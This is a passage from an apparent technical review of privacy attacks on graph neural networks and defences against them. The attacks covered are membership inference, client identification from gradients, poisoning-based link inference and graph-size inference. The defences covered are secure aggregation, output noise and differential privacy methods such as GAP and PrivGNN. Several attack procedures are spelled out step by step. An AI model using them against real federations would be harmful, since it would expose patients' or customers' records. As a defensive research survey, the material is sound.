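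CC-MIA was also much weaker against other designs, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.65 for GAT and 0.61 to 0.72 for GraphSAGE on the same three graphs. For each target, Li and colleagues reported the result from the shadow graph that worked best, which a real attacker could not identify in advance. Without a shadow graph, the AUC fell below 0.60 on Cora and PubMed, so being a client did not help much without suitable public data.

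Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026), report higher success with the original shadow-model attack, which needs only the model's answers and was right 84% to 92% of the time on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. However, they used 80% of the nodes for training. If the test nodes had the same proportion of members, an attacker who called every node a member would be right 80% of the time.

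*DG-CoLearn* (2026), which proposes a system for training on changing graphs, argues that clients can't carry out such attacks because they never see each other's graphs and so have nothing to query. Hiding the graphs protects records that the attacker knows nothing about. But a hospital often has its own record of a patient who was also treated elsewhere, and can query the model with that record.

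### Reading other clients' updates

The second part of CC-MIA identifies which client holds a node. This can be more revealing than membership alone. Learning that one of ten hospitals trained on a patient's record says little about the patient, but learning that it was the psychiatric hospital says a lot. The attacker intercepts the gradients that clients send to the server and proceeds as follows:

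1. For each client, the attacker invents a graph and calculates the gradient it would produce under the global model.
2. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the invented features and edges to make this gradient point in the same direction as the intercepted one. The method favours graphs with few edges and similar neighbours.
3. The attacker feeds the reconstructed graph to the global model and averages the first-layer representations for each class. These averages are the client's prototypes.
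4. The attacker compares the candidate with every client's prototype for the candidate's class and picks the client with the closest match.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the candidate's label, the labels in each client's graph and how dense the edges are. The next table shows the share of nodes that the attack assigned to the right client. The third column gives the best result across the three citation graphs and five training methods, so it is higher than an attacker should expect. The last two columns give results for individual graphs with FedAvg training.

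| Clients | Random guess | Best of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed | DBLP | Computer science co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 65% | 53% | 42% |
| 4 | 25% | 56% | 43% | 37% |
| 5 | 20% | 56% | 37% | 35% |
| 6 | 17% | 42% | 33% | 29% |
| 7 | 14% | 54% | 32% | 27% |
| 8 | 13% | 36% | 31% | 26% |
| 9 | 11% | 32% | 30% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 23% | 22% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline because splitting the graphs with METIS gave each client a different mix of classes. Suppose there are three classes and three clients with 100 nodes each, and each client has 60 nodes of a different class and 20 of each of the other two. An attacker who knows these counts would be right 60% of the time by always guessing the client with the most nodes of the candidate's class. Comparing the attack with this rule would show how much the reconstructed graphs improve accuracy.

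The reconstruction results are also puzzling. Li and colleagues report that the errors in the reconstructed features are less than 0.5% of the features' size. With such accurate copies, an attacker should be able to identify the candidate's owner almost every time by looking for a near-exact match. The reported errors are probably not on the scale that their formula implies.

Secure aggregation would block this part of CC-MIA, because the attacker would intercept only masked numbers. Ordinary encryption of the connection would also keep other clients from reading the gradients, but the server could still read them. Neither measure affects the membership part, which doesn't use intercepted gradients.

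According to *DG-CoLearn*, most attacks that reconstruct data from gradients assume the attacker is a curious server, which already receives the updates. *GraphDLG* (2026) instead considers an eavesdropper, possibly another client, who uses gradients and similar graphs to recover a private graph's features and edges.

*Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) shows that a server can also estimate what share of a client's nodes belongs to each class. This could reveal how common tumours are among a hospital's patients. The server sets up practice federations with similar data and records how the clients' last-layer weights change over 50 rounds. It then trains a model to predict each client's class shares from these changes.

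The attack's error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated class shares, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. When Cora's classes were divided randomly among ten clients, the error was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for a random guess. But when one class dominated a client's data, the error was 1.10, worse than the 0.97 for a random guess. The attack also did worse than guessing on CiteSeer and PubMed when the client had only one class. It may therefore fail for a specialist clinic, where the class shares could be most sensitive.

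An active attack called EC-LDA, used for comparison, had an error below 0.1 in every test. The server shrinks the global model's weights before sending them out, which makes the clients' updates more revealing. Shrinking them also lowers the model's accuracy and makes the attack easier to detect.

An experiment on images shows how much individual updates can add to membership inference. In *FedMIA* (2025), Zhu, Li and colleagues consider a server that calculates the loss on a candidate image under every client's model in every round. The other clients did not train on the image, so their losses provide a baseline for non-members. With ten clients training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this attack had a TPR of 57% at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 0.4% for a black-box attack based on the loss. Comparing gradients instead of losses raised the TPR to 69%.

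### Disturbing one node and watching the others

A client can also interfere with training to find links that cross into other clients' graphs. In the attack by Yang and colleagues, a hospital has a patient *u* in its own graph and wants to know which patients elsewhere have links to *u*:

1. When the model has almost converged, the attacker records its prediction vectors for a set of target nodes.
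2. For about 40 rounds, the attacker poisons *u*. The black-box version gives *u* a false label. The white-box version uses gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the loss on *u*. Both continue to train normally on the attacker's other nodes.
3. The attacker queries the new global model about the same target nodes and measures how far each prediction vector has moved.
4. The attacker labels the nodes that moved most as direct neighbours of *u*, and uses lower thresholds for nodes two or three steps away.

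The attacker sets the thresholds by running the attack on its own subgraph, where it knows the distances. It measures the change in a target's prediction with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the prediction changes from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. If it changes only to 0.79 and 0.21, the divergence is about 0.0003.

The black-box attack requires control over the training software, because the attacker must combine several updates and rescale the result before sending it. This conflicts with the assumption that the attacker controls only its data and sees only the model's outputs. The white-box version describes an ordinary client more realistically.

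The table shows precision followed by recall for GCNs trained with FedAvg by five clients, one of them malicious. An inferred neighbour counts as correct only if the attack also gets its distance right. The first two rows are attacks designed for central models.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of predictions | 38%; 47% | 37%; 48% | 37%; 46% |
| LinkTeller | 77%; 85% | 73%; 79% | 79%; 87% |
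| False label (black-box) | 93%; 97% | 89%; 93% | 92%; 96% |
| Gradient ascent (white-box) | 95%; 99% | 91%; 95% | 93%; 97% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with another test of the gradient-ascent version on Cora. The attack separated direct neighbours from unconnected nodes with an AUC of 0.98, but from nodes two steps away with an AUC of only 0.72. If one threshold correctly classified 97% of direct neighbours and 97% of nodes two steps away, the second AUC would be at least 0.94. The attack therefore seems good at finding people close to *u* in the graph, but much less able to tell a direct contact from a contact's contact.

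Yang and colleagues argue that the disturbance reaches the target through messages along cross-client edges, so unconnected nodes hardly change. But in basic federated training no messages cross between clients, so the disturbance can reach other clients' nodes only through the shared weights, which affect every node, especially those with features like those of *u*. Linked nodes in citation graphs are often similar, so the attack may partly detect similarity rather than links. Comparing linked and unlinked nodes that are equally similar to *u* would test this.

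Yang and colleagues did not test clients that share no nodes, such as banks with no customers in common. Their main tests used an overlap rate of 0.3, which determines how many nodes clients share. On Cora, raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the precision of gradient ascent from 90% to 98%.

They tested several defences that change how the server combines updates or try to detect malicious clients. The next table gives precision and recall for GCNs on Cora.

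| Defence | How it works | False label | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The server averages all updates | 93%; 97% | 95%; 99% |
| Median | The server takes the median of each weight | 89%; 92% | 90%; 94% |
| FoolsGold | The server looks for suspicious similarities between updates | 85%; 88% | 86%; 90% |
| Fang | The server leaves out updates that seem harmful | 77%; 80% | 79%; 81% |
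| FLTrust | The server compares updates with a trusted one | 75%; 77% | 76%; 79% |
| FLDetector | The server removes clients whose updates differ from predictions | 74%; 77% | 70%; 73% |

FLDetector was the most effective defence, particularly against gradient ascent, which produces a more unusual update than a false label does. Even with it, most of the inferred neighbours were correct.

Without a defence, the gradient ascent attack cut the global model's training accuracy on Cora from about 95% to 71%, and accuracy recovered only to 83–85% after the attack stopped. Each attack tests only one node, so checking many patients one after another would disrupt training for hundreds of rounds. A federation that tracks accuracy would probably notice, although it might not know which client was responsible.

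### Inferring the size of another client's graph

*PIAFGNN* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which one client tries to infer how many nodes and edges another client's graph has. In the system it attacks, the server averages and returns gradients for the node representations as well as for the weights. The attacker trains a generator to produce a plausible contribution from the target client, one that reproduces the server's average when combined with the known contributions. A classifier trained on shadow graphs then predicts the node and edge counts from the reconstructed representations.

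With 15 clients, the attack was right more than 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its highest accuracy for the number of nodes was 82.8%, with GCNs, close to the 83.4% of an attack on central GNNs. Controlling three clients instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 6.8%.

It is not clear how the attack can single out one client. If two honest clients take part in every round with equal weight, swapping their graphs would not change the server's averages. The attacker would receive the same information and have no basis for changing its guess about either client. The results may therefore show that the attack can infer properties the clients' graphs share, rather than properties that distinguish the target.

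Liu and colleagues also tested noise as a defence. On PubMed, heavy noise reduced the attack's accuracy to 36.5%. But if the task has two equally likely answers, an attacker who notices this can reverse every guess and be right 63.5% of the time. The noise also reduced the model's accuracy, by as much as 40.3% on Cora. Liu and colleagues conclude that noise is not a very effective defence.

### What secure aggregation leaves open

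The table sorts the attacks by the channel they use, assuming an honest server and enough clients to hide each update in the total.

| Channel | Attack | What the attacker tries to learn | Does secure aggregation block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates in transit | CC-MIA, client identification | Which client holds a node | Yes |
| Updates in transit | Fed-Listing | A client's mix of classes | Yes |
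| Updates in transit | FedMIA, on images | Whether a certain client trained on a record | Yes |
| Successive global models | CS-MIA | Whether a record was in the training data | No |
| Successive global models | Poisoning | Links to a node the attacker controls | No |
| Successive global models | PIAFGNN | The size of another client's graph | No |
| Finished model, including its weights | CC-MIA, membership | Whether any client trained on a node | No |
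| Finished model's answers | Shadow-model attack | Whether any client trained on a node | No |

An ordinary customer can carry out only the shadow-model attack. For the others, an attacker must take part in the federated training, control the server or have access to its traffic, unless someone publishes the weights.

Secure aggregation can also make poisoning harder to stop. The defences that Yang and colleagues tested compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. To have both protections, a federation needs a protocol that can check each update without revealing it.

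## Defences against membership inference

Secure aggregation does not change the finished model's answers, so the owner needs other defences to stop membership inference through them. The easiest to apply change only what the service accepts or returns, not the trained model. Each of these weakens some attacks, but an attacker can often switch to a different one. Differential privacy (DP) limits every membership inference attack, but it requires retraining the model and usually makes it less accurate.

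### Returning only labels

An owner can hide the probabilities and return only the predicted label. When He and colleagues did this for GraphSAGE on the extended version of Cora, the accuracy of their combined attack fell from 76.7% to 53.7%. But their attacker used only the returned labels and did not check whether they were correct. An attacker who knows the true labels can still guess "member" whenever the model is right. With the 26.1-point accuracy gap on CiteSeer, this method would be right about 63% of the time.

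The label-only attack by Conti and colleagues reaches an accuracy of around 60% by checking whether the target model's predictions are correct. It also identifies a few members fairly reliably. At a false positive rate of 1%, its true positive rate was between 2.6% and 6.5%, even though the target models had been trained to limit overfitting.

Conti and colleagues then tested whether four common training techniques would stop their attack on a GCN that overfitted a version of Cora. Without any of them, the attack was right 59.6% of the time. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered this to 57.3%, and batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, lowered it to 58.6%. Dropout, which ignores random parts of the network during training, and jumping knowledge, which passes every layer's output to the last layer, raised it slightly. Combining weight decay, dropout and jumping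 knowledge lowered the attack's accuracy to 49.7%, no better than guessing, but adding batch normalisation raised it to 61.3%, probably because rescaling the outputs cancels much of the effect of smaller weights.

The 49.7% may not mean that the defence succeeded. Conti and colleagues used very strong weight decay, which may have kept the models from learning much that could leak, and they did not report how accurate the defended models were.

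### Noisy probabilities and altered neighbourhoods

Olatunji and colleagues keep the probabilities but add random noise to them. Separate noise for each class can easily change which class has the highest probability, so they also tried a version in which the service shuffles the classes, divides them into two to four groups and adds the same random number to every probability in a group. Suppose the model gives four classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first and third classes share a group. If the service subtracts 0.1 from that group and adds 0.2 to the other, it returns 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.25. The first class still has the highest probability, but the model looks much less confident.

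Their other defence keeps at most three of the queried node's direct neighbours, chosen at random, along with those neighbours' own surroundings. The service removes the other direct neighbours before running the model, because the attack classifier tended to make the same guess about a node and its neighbours.

The table shows the attack's AUC against GCNs with each defence. The cost is the share of nodes whose predicted label the defence changes.

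| Graph | Separate noise, no labels changed | Grouped noise, no labels changed | Grouped noise, 10% of labels changed | Sampled neighbours, no labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CiteSeer | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| PubMed | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Flickr | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Reddit | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Noise that changes no labels gave little protection, and it gives none against a label-only attack, because the labels stay the same. Stronger noise helped more, but changing one label in ten is a large sacrifice when the attack's AUC was still about 0.7 on Cora and CiteSeer. If the service draws new noise for every query, an attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the noise to a tenth. To prevent this, the service would have to add the same noise whenever it receives the same query.

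Sampling neighbours looks much better, especially on Flickr and Reddit, where nodes have many links. It also distorted the probabilities far less than noise did. But the attack's recall and AUC were both exactly 0.5 on these two graphs, which suggests that the attack classifier made the same prediction for every node. It was trained on unaltered outputs and may simply have failed on altered ones. An attacker who knows about the defence could sample neighbours in the same way when querying the shadow model, then train a new classifier on the results.

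Removing neighbours also makes each query more like a 0-hop query, which He and colleagues found reveals more about membership than a 2-hop query does. If callers supply the neighbourhood, an attacker can send a node without any edges, so the service has nothing to remove. The label-only attack already includes such queries. Owners should also check how much accuracy they would lose on their own graphs, because Khosla found that removing every edge cut a GCN's test accuracy on Cora from 79.9% to 62.1%.

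He and colleagues instead added random edges to the training graph. With 20 times as many added edges as real ones, the accuracy of their combined attack on CiteSeer fell from 80.1% to 66.0%. On the LastFM network it fell from 68.7% to 58.4%, but the model's own accuracy also fell, from 81.9% to 73.3%. The added edges mix more neighbours into each node's representation, which obscures the node's own features and so makes both the attack and the model less accurate.

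### What differential privacy guarantees

DP makes any set of possible models almost equally likely whether or not a given record was in the training data. Consider the set of models for which a particular attacker would answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of getting one of these models is the attack's TPR. If it was not, the probability is the FPR. The definition therefore gives

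$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

Developers usually make δ smaller than one divided by the number of records, so it hardly affects the results below.

| ε | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

With ε = 8, the formula's upper bound on the TPR at an FPR of 1% is about 30, which does not limit the attack because a TPR cannot exceed 1. The bound starts to limit the attack only when the FPR is below about 0.03%. The best attack that Lassila and colleagues ran on CiteSeer had a TPR of 47.5% at an FPR of 1%, which any ε below about 3.9 (ln 47.5) would rule out. Their best result on PubMed with eight shadow models was a TPR of 5.2% at the same FPR, and ruling it out would take an ε below about 1.6.

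The limit applies whether the attacker sees labels, probabilities or all of the model's weights, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds the other training records fixed, so it does not cover clues from how the owner chose the nodes. It also covers only what reaches the attacker through the trained model. Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022) point out in *GAP* that a GNN reads graph data again each time it makes a prediction. If a service answers queries using a private graph, its answers can reveal that graph even if the owner trained the weights with DP, so the owner needs to protect both training and prediction.

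### Hiding an edge or a whole node

To apply DP to a graph, the owner has to decide what counts as one record. Edge-level DP hides the presence of a single edge. Node-level DP hides a node together with its features, label and all its edges. Sajadmanesh and colleagues recommend edge-level DP only where the features and labels are public or not sensitive. Edge-level DP is the wrong choice against node membership inference because the model may still memorise a person's features and label.

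Edge-level DP also protects one friendship much better than all of a person's friendships together. Removing ten edges means applying the definition ten times, so an edge-level ε of 1 becomes an ε of 10 for all the links of someone with ten friends. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) finds that edge-level methods do not adequately protect the graph's overall structure either.

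Node-level DP is harder to achieve because one node affects many others. If every node passes messages to at most ten others, a node in a two-layer GNN can affect up to 111 predictions: its own, those of the ten nodes it sends messages to, and those of the 100 nodes that these ten send messages to. (If every link runs both ways, the maximum is 101, because one of each neighbour's ten links leads back to the node.) With separate records and an ordinary classifier, removing one record from the training set removes one prediction from the loss and doesn't change the others.

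Real graphs often have no such limit on the number of links. *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (2026) notes that in a sparse graph, one node can account for a constant fraction of the data. If 1,000 people have 2,000 links between them and one person has 500 of them, hiding that person means hiding a quarter of the links.

Owners therefore usually cap the number of links per node before training. But if the rule for choosing which links to keep depends on the whole graph, adding one node can change the links kept far away from it, and DP would have to hide those changes too. The same paper gives a method that selects links at random so that adding or removing a node hardly changes which links are likely to be kept in the rest of the graph. Any algorithm that is private for graphs with capped links can then run on the result. Capping also discards data, and according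 to *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (2026), earlier general methods of this kind give poor accuracy when the cap is very small.

### Noisy gradients

The standard way to train an ordinary network with DP is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the owner calculates a gradient for every record in a batch, shortens any gradient longer than a limit *C*, sums the gradients and adds random noise proportional to *C*. Removing one record changes the sum by at most *C*, and noise of this size hides the change.

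In the two-layer GNN above, removing a node removes its own gradient, which has a length of at most *C*, and can change the gradients of 110 other nodes. Each of those gradients could reverse direction, a change of up to 2*C*. The sum of the gradients can therefore change by as much as 221*C*, so the owner would need 221 times as much noise for the same privacy in one training step.

In 2021, Daigavane and colleagues adapted DP-SGD to GNNs by capping the number of links per node and using only one layer. With a cap of ten links, a node can affect at most 11 predictions, compared with 111 in a two-layer GNN. They also trained on random samples of the data, which reduces the privacy loss because a given node is absent from most training steps. But a one-layer GNN cannot use information from beyond a node's direct neighbours, and the method protects only training, so a service that reads a private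 graph to answer queries needs additional noise.

Both 2026 papers develop noisy gradient descent for a related task in which each training example, such as an email thread, belongs to a pair of people. Removing one person removes or changes all their conversations. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* examines whether full node-level protection can match the accuracy of an earlier approach that treats the graph as fixed and protects only the examples attached to it.

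### Noisy aggregation

GAP, the method of Sajadmanesh and colleagues, avoids adding noise to the message passing at every training step. It works as follows:

1. The owner trains an encoder, an ordinary network without edges, that compresses each node's features into a short list of numbers (16 in the experiments).
2. The owner scales every list to length 1, adds up the lists of each node's neighbours and adds random noise to each sum.
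3. The owner scales the noisy sums to length 1 and repeats the second step to reach nodes further away, up to *K* steps. The results go into storage.
4. The owner trains a classifier on the stored results and the encoded features, without using the edges again.

The private edges affect only *K* noisy calculations, however long the classifier trains. Predictions for nodes in the training graph use the stored results, so answering more queries about them reveals nothing further about the edges. For a new graph, the service runs the noisy aggregation once more. If it drew new noise for every query about that graph, the privacy loss would grow with each query.

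With noise of standard deviation σ, GAP satisfies edge-level DP with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{K}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2K \ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

With *K* = 2, σ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁷, ε ≈ 4.3. The noise added to a vector of 16 numbers has a typical length of about 8. A node with 62 neighbours, the average in one of the test graphs, sums 62 vectors of length 1, so the sum can be as long as 62. If the neighbours' vectors are reasonably similar, the noise is small compared with their sum.

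For node-level DP, removing a node can change the sums of up to *D* other nodes, where *D* is the cap on links, so σ must grow by a factor of √*D* to keep the same ε. With *D* = 100, σ rises from 2 to 20 and the typical length of the noise rises from 8 to 80, more than the longest possible sum for the node with 62 neighbours. The owner must also train the encoder and classifier with DP-SGD, because both use the features and labels, and this training uses up part of the total ε.

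The table shows test accuracy on three graphs. The Facebook graph links students at one university who are friends, and the model predicts their class year. The Reddit graph links two posts if the same user commented on both. The Amazon graph links products that customers buy together. A node has on average 62 neighbours in the Facebook graph, 209 in the Reddit graph and 22 in the Amazon graph.

| Protection | Method | ε | Facebook | Reddit | Amazon |
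|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GAP without noise | – | 80.0% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| None | GraphSAGE | – | 83.2% | 99.1% | 92.7% |
| Edge | GAP | 4 | 76.3% | 98.7% | 83.8% |
| Edge | GraphSAGE on a noisy graph | 4 | 50.4% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| Edge | MLP without edges | 0 | 50.8% | 82.4% | 71.1% |
| Node | GAP | 8 | 63.2% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| Node | GraphSAGE with noisy gradients | 8 | 37.2% | 60.5% | 27.5% |
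| Node | MLP with DP-SGD | 8 | 50.2% | 81.5% | 73.6% |

Edge-level protection reduced GAP's accuracy by less than one percentage point on Reddit and about seven on Amazon. Node-level protection reduced it by about 5 points on Reddit, 14 on Amazon and 17 on Facebook, even with twice the ε. The noise is smaller relative to the sum when a node has more neighbours, so accuracy falls less on dense graphs. On Amazon, the sparsest of the three, node-level GAP was only four points more accurate than an MLP that ignores the edges.

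Training with noisy gradients did much worse than ignoring the graph. Sajadmanesh and colleagues attribute this to the single layer and to the noise they had to add when answering queries, so the result does not show how well noisy gradients would do if only training needed protection.

Adding noise to the edges themselves also failed to beat the MLP on Facebook and Amazon. In the basic version, the owner flips each possible edge with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). The Facebook graph has about 700 million ordered pairs of nodes. With ε = 4, the owner would flip about 1.8% of them and create over 12 million false edges, compared with 2.1 million real ones. Sajadmanesh and colleagues used a version that creates fewer false edges, but it still destroyed most of the useful structure.

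They also tested how well node-level DP stops the shadow-model attack. The table shows the attack's AUC.

| Graph | GAP, no DP | GAP, ε = 16 | MLP, no DP | MLP, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Reddit | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Amazon | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

An ε of 16 gives no useful guarantee at any realistic FPR, but in practice it reduced the attack on GAP to little better than guessing. The DP guarantee has to hold for the worst possible dataset and attacker, and this attacker was much weaker than that. Part of the improvement may also have come from shorter training, since the node-level private models trained for 10 passes through the data and the others for 100. An AUC near 0.5 also doesn't prove that every member is safe, because the attacks of Lassila and colleagues identified some members on graphs where this kind of classifier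 did no better than guessing.

*Graph Learning* (2025), a survey, reports a later critique of GAP's node-level guarantee. The critique describes fundamental privacy flaws in GAP's node embeddings and includes a proof that such embeddings cannot combine strong privacy with acceptable accuracy. One difficulty is that the features of the node being classified reach the classifier without noise. Strict node-level DP would have to hide those features even in the node's own prediction, which would make an accurate prediction impossible.

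*Differentially Private Decoupled Graph Convolutions for Multigranular Topology Protection* (2023) therefore uses a definition that limits what the predictions for other nodes reveal about a node, but not what its own prediction reveals. GAP meets this definition. The exception matters little when the attacker already knows a node's features and submits them, because membership could then be revealed by the node's effect on the trained weights, which DP-SGD limits. It matters more if the service stores the features and the attacker wants to learn them.

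The paper also proposes a model that processes the edges separately from the features, which *Graph Learning* reports achieved better accuracy for the same privacy on seven benchmarks. ProGAP, a successor to GAP, instead trains the model in stages, and each stage learns from the noisy sums stored by the previous ones. Later sums can therefore use representations that already contain some graph information, whereas GAP's encoder never uses the edges.

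### Releasing a student trained on noisy labels

*Releasing Graph Neural Networks with Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2021) proposes PrivGNN, which keeps every model trained on private data out of the service. The owner needs a public graph of the same kind:

1. For each public node to be labelled, the owner draws a random sample of the private data and trains a teacher GNN on it.
2. The teacher predicts the public node's label, with random noise added.
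3. The owner trains a student GNN on the public graph with these noisy labels, and deploys only the student.

The earlier tests by Agbaje and colleagues showed that a student can leak information about its teacher's training nodes even if it was not trained on them. PrivGNN limits this leak with noise and random sampling. Each label adds to the total privacy loss, ε. If each adds 0.05, simple addition gives a total of 10 for 200 labels, although more precise accounting gives a lower figure. After that, the student can answer any number of queries without further privacy loss, and it can use the public graph without exposing private edges.

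The main limitation is the need for a public graph. Citation networks are easy to find, but a hospital is unlikely to have a public network of similar patients. A student model trained on a very different graph may also do poorly on the hospital's own.

### Whose data to hide in federated training

A federation can use the same edge-level and node-level definitions, but the guarantee is weaker for records that several clients hold. Suppose every bank trains with a node-level ε of 1 for the whole training run. If each customer has an account at only one bank and the banks train on separate subgraphs, the combined guarantee is still ε = 1. But a customer with accounts at three banks affects three sets of updates, so the total ε for that customer can reach 3. Edge-level DP has the same problem when two banks record the same payment.

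The federation can also use client-level DP, which protects every node and edge a client holds by hiding any change to that client's graph. It needs far more noise when there are few clients. If the server limits each update to length *C* and averages *N* of them, one client can change the average by up to 2*C*/*N*. That is 0.2*C* with ten clients and 0.002*C* with 1,000, so the smaller federation needs 100 times as much noise. Client-level DP therefore suits thousands of phones better than ten hospitals. The hospitals may not need it if everyone knows they take part and only the patients' records are secret.

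### Who adds the noise

*A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes global DP, in which a trusted party collects the raw data and adds noise to the result, from local DP, in which people add noise to their data before sending it. Sajadmanesh and colleagues describe an earlier GNN that used local DP, with each user adding noise to their own features and label. The server trained the model using edges it already knew, so this design cannot help if the edges are private.

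In federated learning, clients send updates instead of raw data, and either the clients or the server can add the noise. Suppose that 16 clients have equal weight, that changing one node alters its client's update by at most *s*, and that the chosen ε requires noise with a standard deviation *z* times the change to be hidden.

- **Client noise:** Each client adds noise of *zs* to its own update. Averaging 16 independent noises leaves noise of *zs*/4 in the global model.
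- **Server noise:** One node can change the average by only *s*/16, so the server adds noise of *zs*/16.

Client noise also protects the data from the server, but in this example it leaves four times as much noise in the model. Secure aggregation can avoid most of this extra noise. Each client adds noise of only *zs*/4, which would be too little to protect its update if the server saw it separately. The noise from all 16 clients adds up to *zs* in the total, or *zs*/16 in the average. The clients then get the accuracy of server noise without trusting the server with their updates, but they must trust one another to add the noise, because each client that leaves it out weakens the protection for the others.

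Both kinds of noise can protect the released model, because its weights depend on the private data only through the noisy updates. The noise guarantees privacy only if the clients limit one node's effect on an update and add up the privacy loss over all rounds. In the test by Song and colleagues, noise without these steps did not stop outsiders from inferring membership.

The next table shows which parties each choice protects a node from. "Yes" means protection up to the chosen ε.

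| Choice | Server | Other clients | Outsiders who query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | Partly, by hiding separate updates | No | No |
| DP noise from each client | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DP noise from the server | No | Yes | Yes |
| Secure aggregation with shared DP noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise only on node representations that clients exchange | Partly | Partly | No |
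| Noise only on the finished model's answers | No | No | Partly |

The last column covers only what the model's weights reveal. If a bank uses its stored subgraph to answer queries, it also needs protection at that step, such as GAP's noisy sums.

### Noise on exchanged representations: CE-FedGNN

Some federated systems instead add noise to protect the representations that clients exchange to make use of cross-client edges. *Provably Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, CE-FedGNN. When a customer of bank A pays a customer of bank B, bank A uses the representation of the payee that bank B last shared. The banks exchange representations, weights and gradient estimates after every 32 training steps.

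The exchange makes the model better at finding money laundering. On a simulated network of payments with about 515,000 accounts and four banks, CE-FedGNN had an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for a model of the same design trained with FedAvg and without the representations of other banks' customers. But the exchange also gives each bank information about individual customers of the other banks, which basic federated training does not do.

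Ordinary DP has to hide the difference between any two possible representations, which here would take so much noise that the representations would be useless. Guo and colleagues use metric DP, which gives a stronger guarantee for two representations that are close together than for two that are far apart. For each account, they measure the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour among the trained representations, then calculate ε for that distance over all the rounds in which the account's bank shares its representation. The table shows the results for the network of 515,000 accounts, with δ = 10⁻⁴.

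| Noise (standard deviation) | ε for the median account | ε that covers 90% of accounts | ε for the most isolated account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 10.1 | 132 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.7 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.5 | 13 |

With the strongest noise, at least 90% of accounts are hard to tell apart from each of their 50 nearest neighbours. Accounts with few similar neighbours get much weaker protection, and unusual records are also often the most exposed to membership inference. Ordinary DP would have to cover a distance of 2, the largest possible between two vectors of length 1. The most isolated account's distance was 0.89, so at each noise level the ordinary ε would be higher than all three values in that row of the table.

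The privacy and accuracy figures may also refer to different scales. Guo and colleagues calculate ε for representations of length 1, but their accuracy tests allow lengths up to 5. If they added the same noise in those tests, it would be five times smaller relative to the maximum length. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 would then give an ε of 10.1 for 90% of accounts, instead of 1.5.

Even on the intended scale, the guarantee limits only how well an observer can tell one account's representation from another's, not how well they can tell whether an account was used in training. It also does not apply to the released model. Guo and colleagues add noise to the averaged weights and gradients, but its standard deviation is only 0.001, and they give no ε for it. They limit each bank's weights to a length of 15, so with four banks, one bank could in principle move the average by up to 7.5,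 thousands of times the noise. The only attack they tested tries to reconstruct an account's features from its shared representation. To protect members from outsiders who query the finished model, the banks would also have to train the weights with DP.

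## Defences against model extraction

Differential privacy does little to stop model extraction, because a surrogate copies the model's general behaviour rather than the effect of any one record. Owners therefore need other defences, which either make the service's answers less useful for training a copy or help the owner prove later that a suspect model is a copy. In GraphIP-Bench, Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds against the twelve attacks described earlier.

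### Rounding, noise and misleading answers

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* describes a trade-off between protection and service quality, because any change to a service's answers can also affect honest customers. The table shows this trade-off for seven defences on Cora, where the undefended model is about 79% accurate. Fidelity is measured against the defended model at a budget of 0.25, and the median covers all twelve attacks.

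| Defence | What the service does | Honest users' accuracy | Median fidelity | Highest fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | Adds a little random noise to the scores | 79.4% | 89.4% | 92.3% |
| Large noise | Adds more random noise | 79.2% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Two-bit rounding | Rounds each probability to one of four values | 73.3% | 83.8% | 86.8% |
| Label only | Returns only the most probable class | 79.6% | 90.2% | 92.9% |
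| Gradient redirection | Alters the scores to steer the surrogate's training off course | 79.8% | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| PRADA | Looks for unusual distances between a customer's queries and interferes if it finds them | 40.2% | 41.9% | 54.5% |
| Adaptive misinformation | Gives wrong answers to queries that look unusual | 41.0% | 57.5% | 62.0% |

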